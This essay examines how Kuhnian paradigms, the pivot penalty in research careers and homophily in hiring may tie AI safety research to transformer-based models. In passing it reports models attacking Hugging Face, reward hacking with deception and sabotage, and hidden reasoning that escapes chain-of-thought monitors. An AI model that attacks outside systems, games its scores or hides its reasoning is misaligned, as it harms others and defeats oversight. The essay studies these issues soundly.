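# How career investments tie AI research and AI safety research to the current paradigm

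## What a research paradigm is, and what it means for safety research to overfit to one

A research paradigm is the set of methods, model problems and standards of success that a community of researchers shares. People who join the community learn its methods, earn a reputation by solving its problems and find jobs with colleagues who value those skills and that reputation. While the paradigm works, these investments make research faster. They may also keep a field in the old paradigm after a better one appears, because the people best qualified to judge a new approach often have the most to lose by adopting it.

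Most leading AI systems belong to a single paradigm, in which developers build large neural networks, mostly of a design called the transformer, pretrain them on text and other data, and then train them further by reinforcement learning. AI safety research, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, has developed around the same systems. If the systems change, some of that work will lose its value. How much depends partly on what safety researchers have learned to do and what employers have paid them to do.

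### Normal science and revolutions

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He meant scientific achievements, recognised by everyone in a field, that for a while supply its members with "model problems and solutions". In a 1969 postscript he admitted to using the word in two senses. The narrower sense is a concrete solved problem that students take as their example. The broader sense is everything that members of a community share, such as beliefs, values and techniques. The broader sense suits AI research, where a common way of building and testing systems unites people more than any one theory does.

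Kuhn called research inside a paradigm normal science, and described most of it as "mop-up work". Newton, for instance, had derived the laws of planetary motion by ignoring the planets' pull on one another. That left a gap between theory and observation, and some of the best mathematicians of the next century worked on closing such gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* lists supplying puzzles first among a paradigm's functions. A physicist after Newton knew which problems were worth years of effort and roughly what a solution would look like.

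When results do not fit the paradigm, researchers usually set them aside or adjust the theory, and the adjustments can multiply. One example is the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Kuhn wrote that by the early 1770s it had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases. Even when adjustments multiply, scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to move to. Kuhn called it a scientific revolution when an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an older one.

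Kuhn thought that such a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed outside it. Astronomers could treat X-rays as simply an addition to knowledge, while physicists who worked on radiation or with cathode ray tubes had to give up part of what they believed. A new AI architecture could likewise require one group of safety researchers to rethink their work without affecting another group.

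Kuhn also quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents". Planck thought it triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. Kuhn's own history gives this only partial support. Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion, and Copernicus had few converts for almost a century after his death. But most of Priestley's contemporaries decided within a decade that Lavoisier's theory fitted the facts better. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel showed a white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which one of his opponents had derived from the theory to show that it was absurd. Kuhn concluded that most scientists can be won over, although some of the older and more experienced may hold out indefinitely. He added that the inventors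 of new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, but conceded in a footnote that this generalisation "badly needs systematic investigation".

Kuhn's ideas may not fully apply to AI. He took his cases from the physical sciences, and his most contested argument is that rival camps disagree about which problems a theory must solve, so no neutral test can settle their dispute. AI research is partly engineering, and two groups with different architectures can often agree that one system translates better or costs less to run. Kuhn's account of training, tools and commitment applies to AI more easily than his argument about rival camps.

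### The layers of the current AI paradigm

The current AI paradigm is a stack of choices, and developers can change one without changing the rest. We can call these choices layers, though they are different from the layers of artificial neurons inside a network.

The current paradigm is built on learning from data. Programmers once wrote a system's rules by hand, but in deep learning a network of many simple connected units finds patterns in examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights.

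Training usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A single number, the loss L, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight w, the training program calculates how much a small change in w would change L, then moves w a little in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating these steps over enormous numbers of examples produces a working model. The procedure doesn't require text or any particular kind of network.

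Pretraining on text is therefore a separate choice. The network receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and the loss is high when it gives the true continuation a low probability. To predict well across much of the written record, a network has to learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning.

Another part of the current paradigm is the architecture, the layout of the network's computation. Most of the best general-purpose models are transformers, neural networks that use an operation called attention to determine which parts of their input are most relevant to one another, such as which earlier word a pronoun refers to.

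The two remaining layers shape what the model does after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for its outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. When the scores come from human preferences, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work towards an answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, including computation spent on chains of thought. Before that, most gains came from larger models and more data. The balance between the layers had therefore already shifted without anyone announcing a new paradigm.

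### Why safety work depends on some layers more than others

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, from fabricated answers to systems that escape human control; and wider effects on work and human autonomy. Technical safety researchers work mostly on the first two. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor them in use and study their internal workings.

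Some of these activities depend very little on the internal structure of the system under study. In a black-box evaluation, a tester gives the system inputs and examines its outputs, so the same test can often run on a system with a quite different structure. Others depend on it heavily, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. A tool that traces attention inside a transformer, for example, would have nothing to trace if the next system had no attention.

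Chain-of-thought monitoring needs a model that reasons in readable text. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that companies use it to check that AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, are not taking unauthorised actions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, whom Kahn interviewed, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

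The table gives, for each layer, one possible replacement and one kind of safety work that the replacement would disturb.

| Layer | Possible replacement | Safety work it would disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | Rules written by hand | Tracing bad behaviour to training examples |
| Gradient descent | Evolutionary search over many candidate networks | Predicting what a given training step will teach |
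| Pretraining on text | Learning from video or simulated worlds | Removing dangerous documents from training text |
| Transformer | A network without attention | Interpretability tools built around attention |
| Reasoning in written text | Reasoning in internal numerical states | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation of expert demonstrations | Preventing models from gaming their scores |

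A change in one layer can weaken work that rests on another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly uses recurrent depth, a change of architecture in which the model runs the same network layers several times before it writes its next piece of text. Kahn reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until models reasoned entirely out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) left open whether the technique has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

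### Lock-in, and good reasons to stay

A field may have good reason to keep to an old approach. Kuhn, comparing science with manufacture, wrote that "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it." Researchers who switched tools at every promising rumour would never learn what their tools could do. Kuhn thought even stubborn resistance was useful, because people convinced that the old paradigm will solve its problems push it hard enough to find out exactly where it fails.

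His treatment of Aristarchus shows how easily hindsight misleads here. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes round the sun, and astronomers ignored him for about eighteen centuries. They were wrong, but they had sensible reasons, even if their neglect now looks scandalous. The earth-centred system of his day had no difficulties that Aristarchus's proposal would have removed, and even Copernicus's much later version was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's system.

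A field is locked in, by contrast, when its members stay with an approach because of what they would lose by leaving, even though an alternative would serve better. Showing lock-in requires evidence that the alternative was better given what was known at the time, even after accounting for what the field would lose by switching, and that members stayed because of what they would lose by leaving.

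Researchers who switch to a new approach lose time learning its methods, and they may also lose standing. A field should weigh the lost time before changing course, but the lost standing can keep researchers from switching even when the field would benefit. Suppose a new approach would benefit the field enough to justify several years of retraining, but a researcher who took it up would publish little for two of those years and miss a promotion. Staying with the current approach is then reasonable for the researcher and bad for the field. If a few hundred researchers face the same choice, the field may keep its current approach even though hardly any of them has made a mistake.

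Safety researchers also have a reason to persist that Kuhn's physicists lacked. Physicists studying the planets could wait for a better theory, but people are already using today's AI systems, and somebody has to find out whether those systems are safe. Work that becomes useless in five years may still have been well worth doing if it prevented harm in the first two.

### Overfitting and portability

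In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its training data so closely, including the noise, that it does badly on new data. Similarly, a research field overfits when researchers tailor their work so closely to current systems that much of its value disappears if those systems change. A technique's portability is how well it keeps its value when the architecture or training method changes.

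This worry already comes up in discussions of alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that steps that reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its training scores, also reduced deception and sabotage in language models. An OpenAI employee took the result as a sign that alignment is solvable. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) called the finding hopeful but was more cautious about generalizing from large language models (LLMs) to all AI.

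A technique can lose its value because the problem it solves goes away or, worse, because the problem remains but the technique stops working. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, nobody would need a method for making that reasoning concise, and the only loss would be the effort spent on the method. A deception detector that works only on transformers, however, would be useless on a successor that could still deceive, and its users might not notice at once.

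Work done under an old paradigm is probably rarely a total loss. Kuhn held that some of normal science's achievements always prove permanent, and that new paradigms usually take over much of the old vocabulary and apparatus. Chemists who believed in phlogiston worked out techniques for telling gases apart, and one of them, Carl Scheele, produced oxygen in experiments designed around the phlogiston theory, a discovery that outlasted the theory. But Lavoisier's chemistry discouraged a question that the phlogiston chemists had asked and answered, why the metals are so much alike, and chemists did not return to such questions until the twentieth century.

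Low portability does not by itself show that a field has chosen badly. Let V be a technique's value if the paradigm lasts, r the fraction of that value it keeps after a change, and p the probability that the change comes before the technique has done its work. Its expected value is

(1 − p)V + p·r·V.

Suppose a specialised technique is worth 10 today and would keep a tenth of its value after a paradigm change, while a general one is worth 7 and would keep nine tenths. If the probability of a change is p, their expected values are 10 − 9p and 7 − 0.7p, which are equal when p is about 0.36. Someone who thinks a change is less likely than that should prefer the specialised technique, although it would lose far more value if the change came. Much of the disagreement about today's safety research is about p and about r, the share of its value that a technique would keep. People who agree about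 both may still disagree about how much protection against the worst case is worth.

The charge that career investments have overfitted AI safety research to the current paradigm therefore needs three claims.

1. Changing direction is costly to researchers, for instance because papers far from an author's earlier work tend to have less impact.
2. Institutions turn that cost into a narrow field, through the people they hire, the results they reward and the projects they fund.
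3. The resulting safety work loses more value under a change of paradigm than a feasible alternative mix of work would.

The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Established researchers might stay where they are while students and newcomers, who have less to lose, go wherever the prospects look best. Kuhn's young inventors did roughly that. For the second claim to be true, newcomers must also be under some pressure, for example from a hiring committee that prefers candidates who work the way its members do.

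The third claim is the hardest to establish, because it compares actual research with research that nobody did. The alternative mix of research has to be feasible, and safety researchers cannot run experiments on systems that do not exist. A mix that would survive any change might also be too vague to make anyone safer, so the comparison has to cover what each mix is worth now as well as what it would keep after a change. The third claim also does not follow from the first two. A field where changing direction sets researchers back and hiring is conservative could still produce durable safety work, if the work that wins people jobs is testing how systems behave, however they are built.

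## What it costs a researcher to change direction

Of the three claims behind the charge of overfitting, the one with the most data behind it is that changing direction sets researchers back. The physicist Mark Raizen's account shows what they stand to lose. Around 2001, he decided to stop working on cold optical lattices after more than a decade. He told Physics Today, for *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, that the decision was difficult because he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field." He also had advantages in switching that many researchers lack. His endowed chair came with unrestricted money, his university contributed more, and the new work required no expensive equipment.

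### Measuring a change of direction

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move from their earlier work and how the new work fares. They describe each paper by the journals it cites. For a given author, they count how often the papers of the previous three years cited each journal, then do the same for the new paper. This produces two lists of numbers, a and b, with one entry per journal. The pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

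pivot size = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of those journals.

Suppose 80% of the references in an author's earlier papers are to journal A and 20% are to journal B, and the new paper reverses the shares. Then a = (0.8, 0.2) and b = (0.2, 0.8). The sum of products is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Each list has length √(0.64 + 0.04), so the two lengths multiply to 0.68. The similarity is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, and the pivot is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53.

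Three papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. An author who had studied the statistics of urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. A researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51 for a paper on a coronavirus vaccine, and one who already worked on coronaviruses scored 0.18.

The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. For patents, Hill and colleagues measured pivots using the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals. If a paper has several authors, its pivot size is their average. Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the most cited 5% from its field and year. If pivoting made no difference, about 5% of papers would be high-impact at every pivot size.

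### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots, or shifts from their authors' earlier work, were high-impact, against 2.2% of those with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. They found it in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields they could test and in a similar share of patent classes, and it has grown over the past five decades. When researchers enter a new broad field, such as a chemist publishing in economics, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to 0.7 and their chance of a high-impact paper drops by roughly 40%.

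Comparing only published papers probably understates the penalty for pivoting, because some pivots never reach a journal. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before journal acceptance) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, while the rate for those with the largest pivots was about 35% lower. Failing to publish in a journal matters less in AI than in medicine, since AI researchers read and cite many preprints that never appear in one.

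Citations are a poor measure of value because they reflect how much attention other researchers paid to a paper, and a correct result that few people are ready for will receive few citations. The study also used two measures that do not depend on academic citations. High-pivot papers were less likely to be cited in patents. Among 802,000 patents held by listed companies, the larger pivots had lower market value, judged by how the company's share price moved on the day the patent issued. But a share price is only investors' guess on one day, and neither measure would capture a result that became important thirty years later or a safety test that prevented an accident.

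*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) presents an independent evaluation of an earlier version of the paper, published by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. The evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but raised several doubts. One was that work in a new area might take longer to earn recognition. However, the penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journal rather than by field. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals.

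The complaint that the study under-explores the benefits of pivoting is harder to answer. The biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu similarly objected in FQxI's *Risky Business* that foundational work comes from people who pivot. A low average would matter little if pivots usually failed but occasionally produced enormously influential work. The citation data give no sign of this. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to rank among the most cited, at cutoffs from the top tenth of all papers to the top thousandth, and the gap was wider at the higher cutoffs.

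The study measures the pivot penalty for individual papers, but a researcher thinking of switching cares about the years that follow. Because the measure looks back only three years, a researcher's fourth or fifth paper in a new field may count as a small pivot. The penalty therefore applies mostly to the first few papers after a switch, and the researcher might then do better than before. However, *What's the best way to change research fields?* describes a separate study of 1.4 million scientists, in which those who switched topics received fewer citations at every stage of their careers than those who stayed. Switching also correlated with more novel ideas.

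### Who pivots, and what happens when they have to

Researchers who pivot are not a random sample. Some may be leaving a topic because their work on it was going badly, and others may never have had a settled speciality. Either would produce a gap in citations even if changing direction did no harm. To reduce this problem, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author. The table gives their estimates for papers from 2005 to 2010, restricted to authors with several papers in the same journal.

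| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of high impact between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 |
|---|---|
| By any authors | 7.5 percentage points |
| By the same author | 4.1 points |
| By the same author, in journals of the same field | 4.3 points |
| By the same author, in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Comparing each author's papers with that author's other papers removes 45% of the penalty. In a different sample of papers, from 2010, it removes about a third. So a good part of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% reflects which researchers pivot, and treating the whole gap as the effect of changing direction overstates that effect. A penalty of four percentage points is still large when only 5% of papers are high-impact.

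Even one author's papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the pivot. For example, a researcher might try something new because of a bad year. Retractions help isolate the pivot's effect because they push people off a topic at a time they did not choose. Hill and colleagues identified 18,505 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers at least twice but had not written it. They compared them with researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year as the retracted one.

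After a retraction, the average pivot size of the affected researchers rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their rate of high-impact papers fell by 0.7 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise implies a penalty of about 19 percentage points for a complete pivot, more than four times the same-author figure in the table. This estimate is valid only if retractions harm these researchers solely by making them pivot. Retractions may also make other people lose interest in the topic, in which case even researchers who did not pivot would lose citations.

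A smaller test in psychology suggests that this happens. It followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, while their rate of high-impact papers fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, would imply that a complete pivot lowers the chance of high impact by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but the failed replications probably hurt these researchers in other ways too. The retraction evidence is therefore stronger on whether forced moves go with weaker work than on how much weaker the work is. It is also the closest of these tests to a change of paradigm, since a retraction makes some of what a researcher knows less useful.

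COVID-19 pulled researchers towards a topic instead. Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become high-impact. They found the penalty again, even though teams on COVID-19 papers were 28% larger than usual for their fields and included unusually many new collaborators. But it was less consistent across fields. Larger pivots went with weaker journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from that year. Some fields produced only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance may account for part of the difference. Journals short of papers on an urgent question may also have accepted newcomers' work more readily.

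### Reputation, readers and missing expertise

A pivot might lower a paper's impact because its author has no reputation in the new field, so reviewers and readers give it less consideration. Established figures may also keep newcomers out, which could be why outsiders tend to enter a field after one of its leading researchers dies. The paper might also lack an audience, because the author's usual readers aren't interested in the new topic and the people who are don't follow the author's work. Or the work might be worse, since a newcomer may choose a less promising question, miss a known result or make a mistake that a specialist would have caught.

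The best way to reduce the penalty for changing direction depends on its cause. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blamed the incentive structure of science. If the cause is lost reputation, hiring committees and funders could fix much of the problem by giving researchers credit for moving into new fields. But if researchers are penalized because they lack expertise in the new field, that credit would encourage weaker papers, and time and money to learn would help them more.

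The last row of the table compares papers by the same author in the same journal, which reach broadly similar readers with the same opportunity to know the author's name. The penalty should disappear in this comparison if reputation and audience fully explained it, but it falls by 26%, from 4.1 points to 3.1. Most of the penalty must therefore have other causes, and the most obvious is missing expertise.

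The split is rough. Both physicists and biologists read a journal such as *Nature*, and the physicists may not recognize a biologist's name, so some of the remaining penalty may be due to reputation. On the other hand, editors may accept a newcomer's paper only when it is unusually good, which would shrink the penalty within a journal even if reputation had nothing to do with it.

Evidence from the papers' references is also mixed. Highly cited papers tend to combine a few unusual pairings of sources with many familiar ones. High-pivot papers have the unusual pairings but fewer of the familiar ones, as one might expect from researchers who do not yet know a field's standard literature. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers with similar mixtures of sources, the penalty hardly changed. It also persisted for larger teams and teams with new collaborators, although their papers had more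 impact overall. If missing expertise is the cause, a co-author's expertise seems to be only a partial substitute for one's own.

Newcomers also face a penalty for changing direction, despite what Kuhn's young inventors might suggest. In the pivot study, the penalty already appears among authors in their first three years of publishing, and across the full sample it grows slightly with career length. In a narrower comparison of each author's own papers, among authors who had published equally often, the newest had the largest penalty, though the estimates are too imprecise to rank the groups with confidence. Early-career researchers have less accumulated expertise to give up, but they often have no permanent job either, and two or three weak papers can matter more to them than to a tenured professor.

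### Whether the penalty applies to AI researchers

These results are harder to apply to AI than the size of the dataset suggests. Ten of the 153 fields showed no penalty, and the three largest of them are in computing: distributed computing, computer hardware, and a residual category of other information and computing sciences. In each, papers with larger pivots were slightly more likely to be high-impact. But all three fields are small, and the larger computer science fields show the usual penalty. The study's supplement gives no separate figure for AI.

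The computing exceptions may be an artefact of the measure. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. If a researcher cites only a conference's 2014 proceedings in one paper and only its 2015 proceedings in the next, the formula gives a pivot of 1, even if both papers are about the same problem. Researchers who keep up with a fast-moving topic would therefore seem to pivot constantly. If they also write highly cited papers, the measure could hide a real penalty for changing direction.

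Using fields instead of journals avoids this problem, but there are only 154 fields for all of science, so a researcher who left game-playing agents for language models might not appear to have moved at all. An analysis of AI would need a finer measure, perhaps one based on the text of papers or the methods they use. Until someone develops one, the claim that AI researchers face a pivot penalty rests mostly on the penalty appearing nearly everywhere else.

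Another limitation is that the main data on papers end in 2015, two years before the transformer appeared, and the additional tests end in 2020. AI tools may since have made it easier to enter an unfamiliar field, because a researcher can now ask a model to explain the literature or write code in an unfamiliar style. That would reduce the penalty if missing expertise causes most of it. So far there is little sign that scientists are using the tools to change fields. FQxI describes a January 2026 study of 41 million papers, by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, which found that AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. Authors who used AI to write their papers published more than three times as many as those who did not.

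### What it takes to make scientists move

The pivot study measures what happens to people who change direction, so it misses the reluctance of those who considered a change and decided against it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money would overcome that reluctance, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency sometimes sets aside money for a topic it chooses and invites applications. Myers compared the wording of these calls with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

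The NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much expected funding to move their next project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Closeness to earlier work affected scientists' decisions to apply far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having earlier work in the top percentile of similarity to a call for applications had about 100 times the effect of having work at the 80th percentile.

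Some of this reluctance may have little to do with switching. NIH staff told Myers that they often use such calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. A topic may have such a gap because scientists find it unpromising, in which case they would want extra money to work on it even if it were close to their current work. Myers also notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. AI researchers can run very different experiments on the same rented computers, so they probably spend less on equipment when they change direction. Researchers in both fields lose the value of years of practice when they switch.

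Paying researchers to change direction may still be worthwhile. The calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers estimated that this might more than make up for the added cost of directing their research. A funder can therefore get good value from supporting work on a neglected problem, if it expects to pay well above the usual rate and accepts that most applicants will come from nearby fields.

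### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the pivot study, had earlier proposed a reason why changing direction might become harder over time. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that because people are born knowing nothing, each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates before it can add anything. He argued that people respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams to cover what they no longer know individually. He found all of these trends among American inventors, who over the years became older at their first patent, switched fields less often and worked in larger teams.

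This theory predicts a growing pivot penalty. If every field becomes deeper, an outsider starts further behind the specialists than an equally able outsider did fifty years ago. The evaluator for The Unjournal suggested a rival explanation, that journals' preferences have changed. If editors and reviewers have come to prefer specialists, the penalty would grow even if newcomers needed to know no more than before. The rise in the penalty over time fits both explanations.

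Jones's argument is less gloomy for anyone facing a change of paradigm, because the burden comes from accumulated knowledge and a new approach has accumulated little. Most pivots in the study took researchers into areas that already had plenty of specialists. Someone who joins a new paradigm in its first year or two competes mainly with other newcomers, so the average penalty may overstate the setback. This may be one reason so many AI researchers could move to language models within a few years. But early movers have other problems. The pivot study's researchers replied to Ogbunu, in FQxI, that new fields are inherently hard. There may be no textbook, no agreed way to tell a good result from a bad one, and few people able to review the work or offer its author a job.

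## How hiring and promotion can preserve a worse paradigm

The people who hire researchers have usually built their own careers in an established paradigm. The candidates they choose go on to judge other candidates, so even a mild preference for work like one's own, which sociologists call homophily, can reinforce itself. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which homophily can keep a worse paradigm dominant permanently, even though its followers are no more biased than their rivals.

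The economist Milton Friedman argued that a shortage of experiments in the social sciences slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it. The model supports Friedman if senior scientists judge candidates without bias, but the false theory may win if they are biased.

The idea came from experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, when entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour. They expected the fitter species to take over. One species always died out, but the survivor was not always the one that did better on its own. Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, attribute this to adult beetles eating the other species' eggs more readily than their own. The more numerous species therefore ate more of its rival's eggs, and its lead grew.

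### The model

Scientists in the model follow one of two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Each tenured (permanently employed) scientist trains students at a rate λ. Students adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. Each student is then evaluated for tenure by one tenured scientist, chosen at random. Those who get tenure train their own students and retire at a rate δ, and the rest leave the profession.

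Unbiased evaluators would look only at the quality of a candidate's research. Work in the better paradigm is better on average, but luck and skill matter too, so evaluators make mistakes. The model describes their mistakes with two terms from statistics:

- The significance, α, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the better paradigm.
- The power, 1 − β, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm. A worse-paradigm candidate therefore gets tenure with probability β.

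Power is higher than significance because candidates from the better paradigm tend to do better work. In a low-power field, power is only a little higher, so evaluators can barely tell candidates from the two paradigms apart.

Bias, ε, changes these probabilities depending on whether the evaluator and the candidate share a paradigm. The table shows these changes, with percentages for α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and ε = 0.3.

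| Evaluator | Chance of tenure, better-paradigm candidate | Chance of tenure, worse-paradigm candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 − α = 70% | β = 60% |
| Biased, from the better paradigm | 1 − (1 − ε)α = 79% | (1 − ε)β = 42% |
| Biased, from the worse paradigm | 1 − (1 + ε)α = 61% | (1 + ε)β = 78% |

Let B and W be the numbers of tenured scientists in the better and worse paradigms, and let σ = B/(B + W) be the better paradigm's share. A candidate meets an evaluator from the better paradigm with probability σ. Averaging over both kinds of evaluator gives a, the chance that a better-paradigm candidate fails, and b, the chance that a worse-paradigm candidate succeeds:

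a = α[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

b = β[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

The number of better-paradigm scientists grows at the rate λ(1 − a) − δ, and the number of worse-paradigm scientists at the rate λb − δ. Differentiating σ = B/(B + W) shows that σ changes at σ(1 − σ) times the difference between these growth rates. Retirement affects both groups equally and cancels out, which leaves

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J, where J = 1 − a − b = 1 − (α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

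J is the gap between the two groups' chances of tenure. The better paradigm gains ground when J is positive and loses it when J is negative. Setting J to zero and solving for σ gives the share at which the direction changes:

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − (α + β)) / ((α + β)ε)]

With the numbers in the table, α + β is 0.9 and σ* = ½[1 − 0.1/0.27], or about 0.31. If the better paradigm starts with 20% of the tenured scientists, about 65% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 71% of its rival's, and its share shrinks towards zero. If it starts with half of the tenured scientists, 70% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 60% of its rival's, and its share grows to nearly 100%.

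If better evidence helps evaluators spot weak work and β falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the formula gives about −0.21, so there is no threshold and the better paradigm wins from any starting share above zero. This happens whenever the power, 1 − β, is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.53 here. The equation describes averages over large numbers, so a real paradigm with three senior supporters could still disappear through bad luck.

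### Why a small bias has a large effect

Although both camps are equally biased, their biases cancel out only when the camps are the same size. Otherwise the larger camp supplies most of the evaluators, so a typical candidate faces its bias more often.

The bias also has to outweigh only the small advantage that better research gives. In the example, better-paradigm candidates start 10 percentage points ahead. When nearly all the evaluators come from the worse paradigm, bias takes 9 points from these candidates and gives their rivals 18, more than cancelling their lead. A bias of about 0.11 would be enough to create a threshold. If evaluators could hardly tell the groups apart, with β at 0.69 and an advantage of one point, a bias of only 0.05 would put the threshold at 40%. As the advantage shrinks to nothing, the threshold approaches 50%, however small the bias is.

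Each decision affects later ones, because successful candidates become evaluators. But the process is slow. If each tenured scientist brings one student up for tenure every five years, a better paradigm with a 20% share loses about two percentage points in a decade. The model therefore fits a settled academic discipline better than a field where a new approach can take over within a few years.

A losing paradigm can recover if power rises, but the smaller its share, the larger the rise has to be. In the example, power is 0.40, and it would have to exceed 0.49 for a better paradigm to recover after its share had fallen to 10%.

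### Where low power comes from

Sometimes nobody has the evidence to decide between two theories. In 1887 the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued that an economy could have more productive capacity than people were willing and able to pay for. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and other economists dismissed or ignored it. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that only the Great Depression provided a powerful test of the old view that supply creates its own demand. After Keynes published his *General Theory* in 1936, economists no longer treated ideas like Crocker's as absurd. AI safety researchers may similarly lack evidence about future systems.

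In other cases the evidence exists, but the people who control promotion do not use it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that the death rate was 76% higher among pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness than among similar patients bled later. John Hughes Bennett later treated 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bleeding them, and none died, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard there. In 1942 a leading medical textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients.

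In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation, saved no more lives than much smaller operations. In 1968 it still made up 86% of breast-cancer operations. Trainees became breast surgeons by showing that they could perform radical mastectomies, so Crile's results did not affect who joined the profession. An AI employer who tests candidates mainly on their fluency with current tools creates the same problem, even without consciously preferring a paradigm.

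These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Akerlof and Michaillat chose each case knowing how it ended, and they did not measure α, β or ε in any of them. The bloodletting case also fits the model less well than the published paper suggests. In the 2017 version, they wrote that bloodletting declined greatly during the nineteenth century because doctors had adopted new theories of the causes of disease. Statistical tests had little to do with the decline. A practice can evidently decline without the rise in power that the model requires.

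### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Some of the most careful evidence that senior scientists keep others out comes from what happens after they die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, selected by measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

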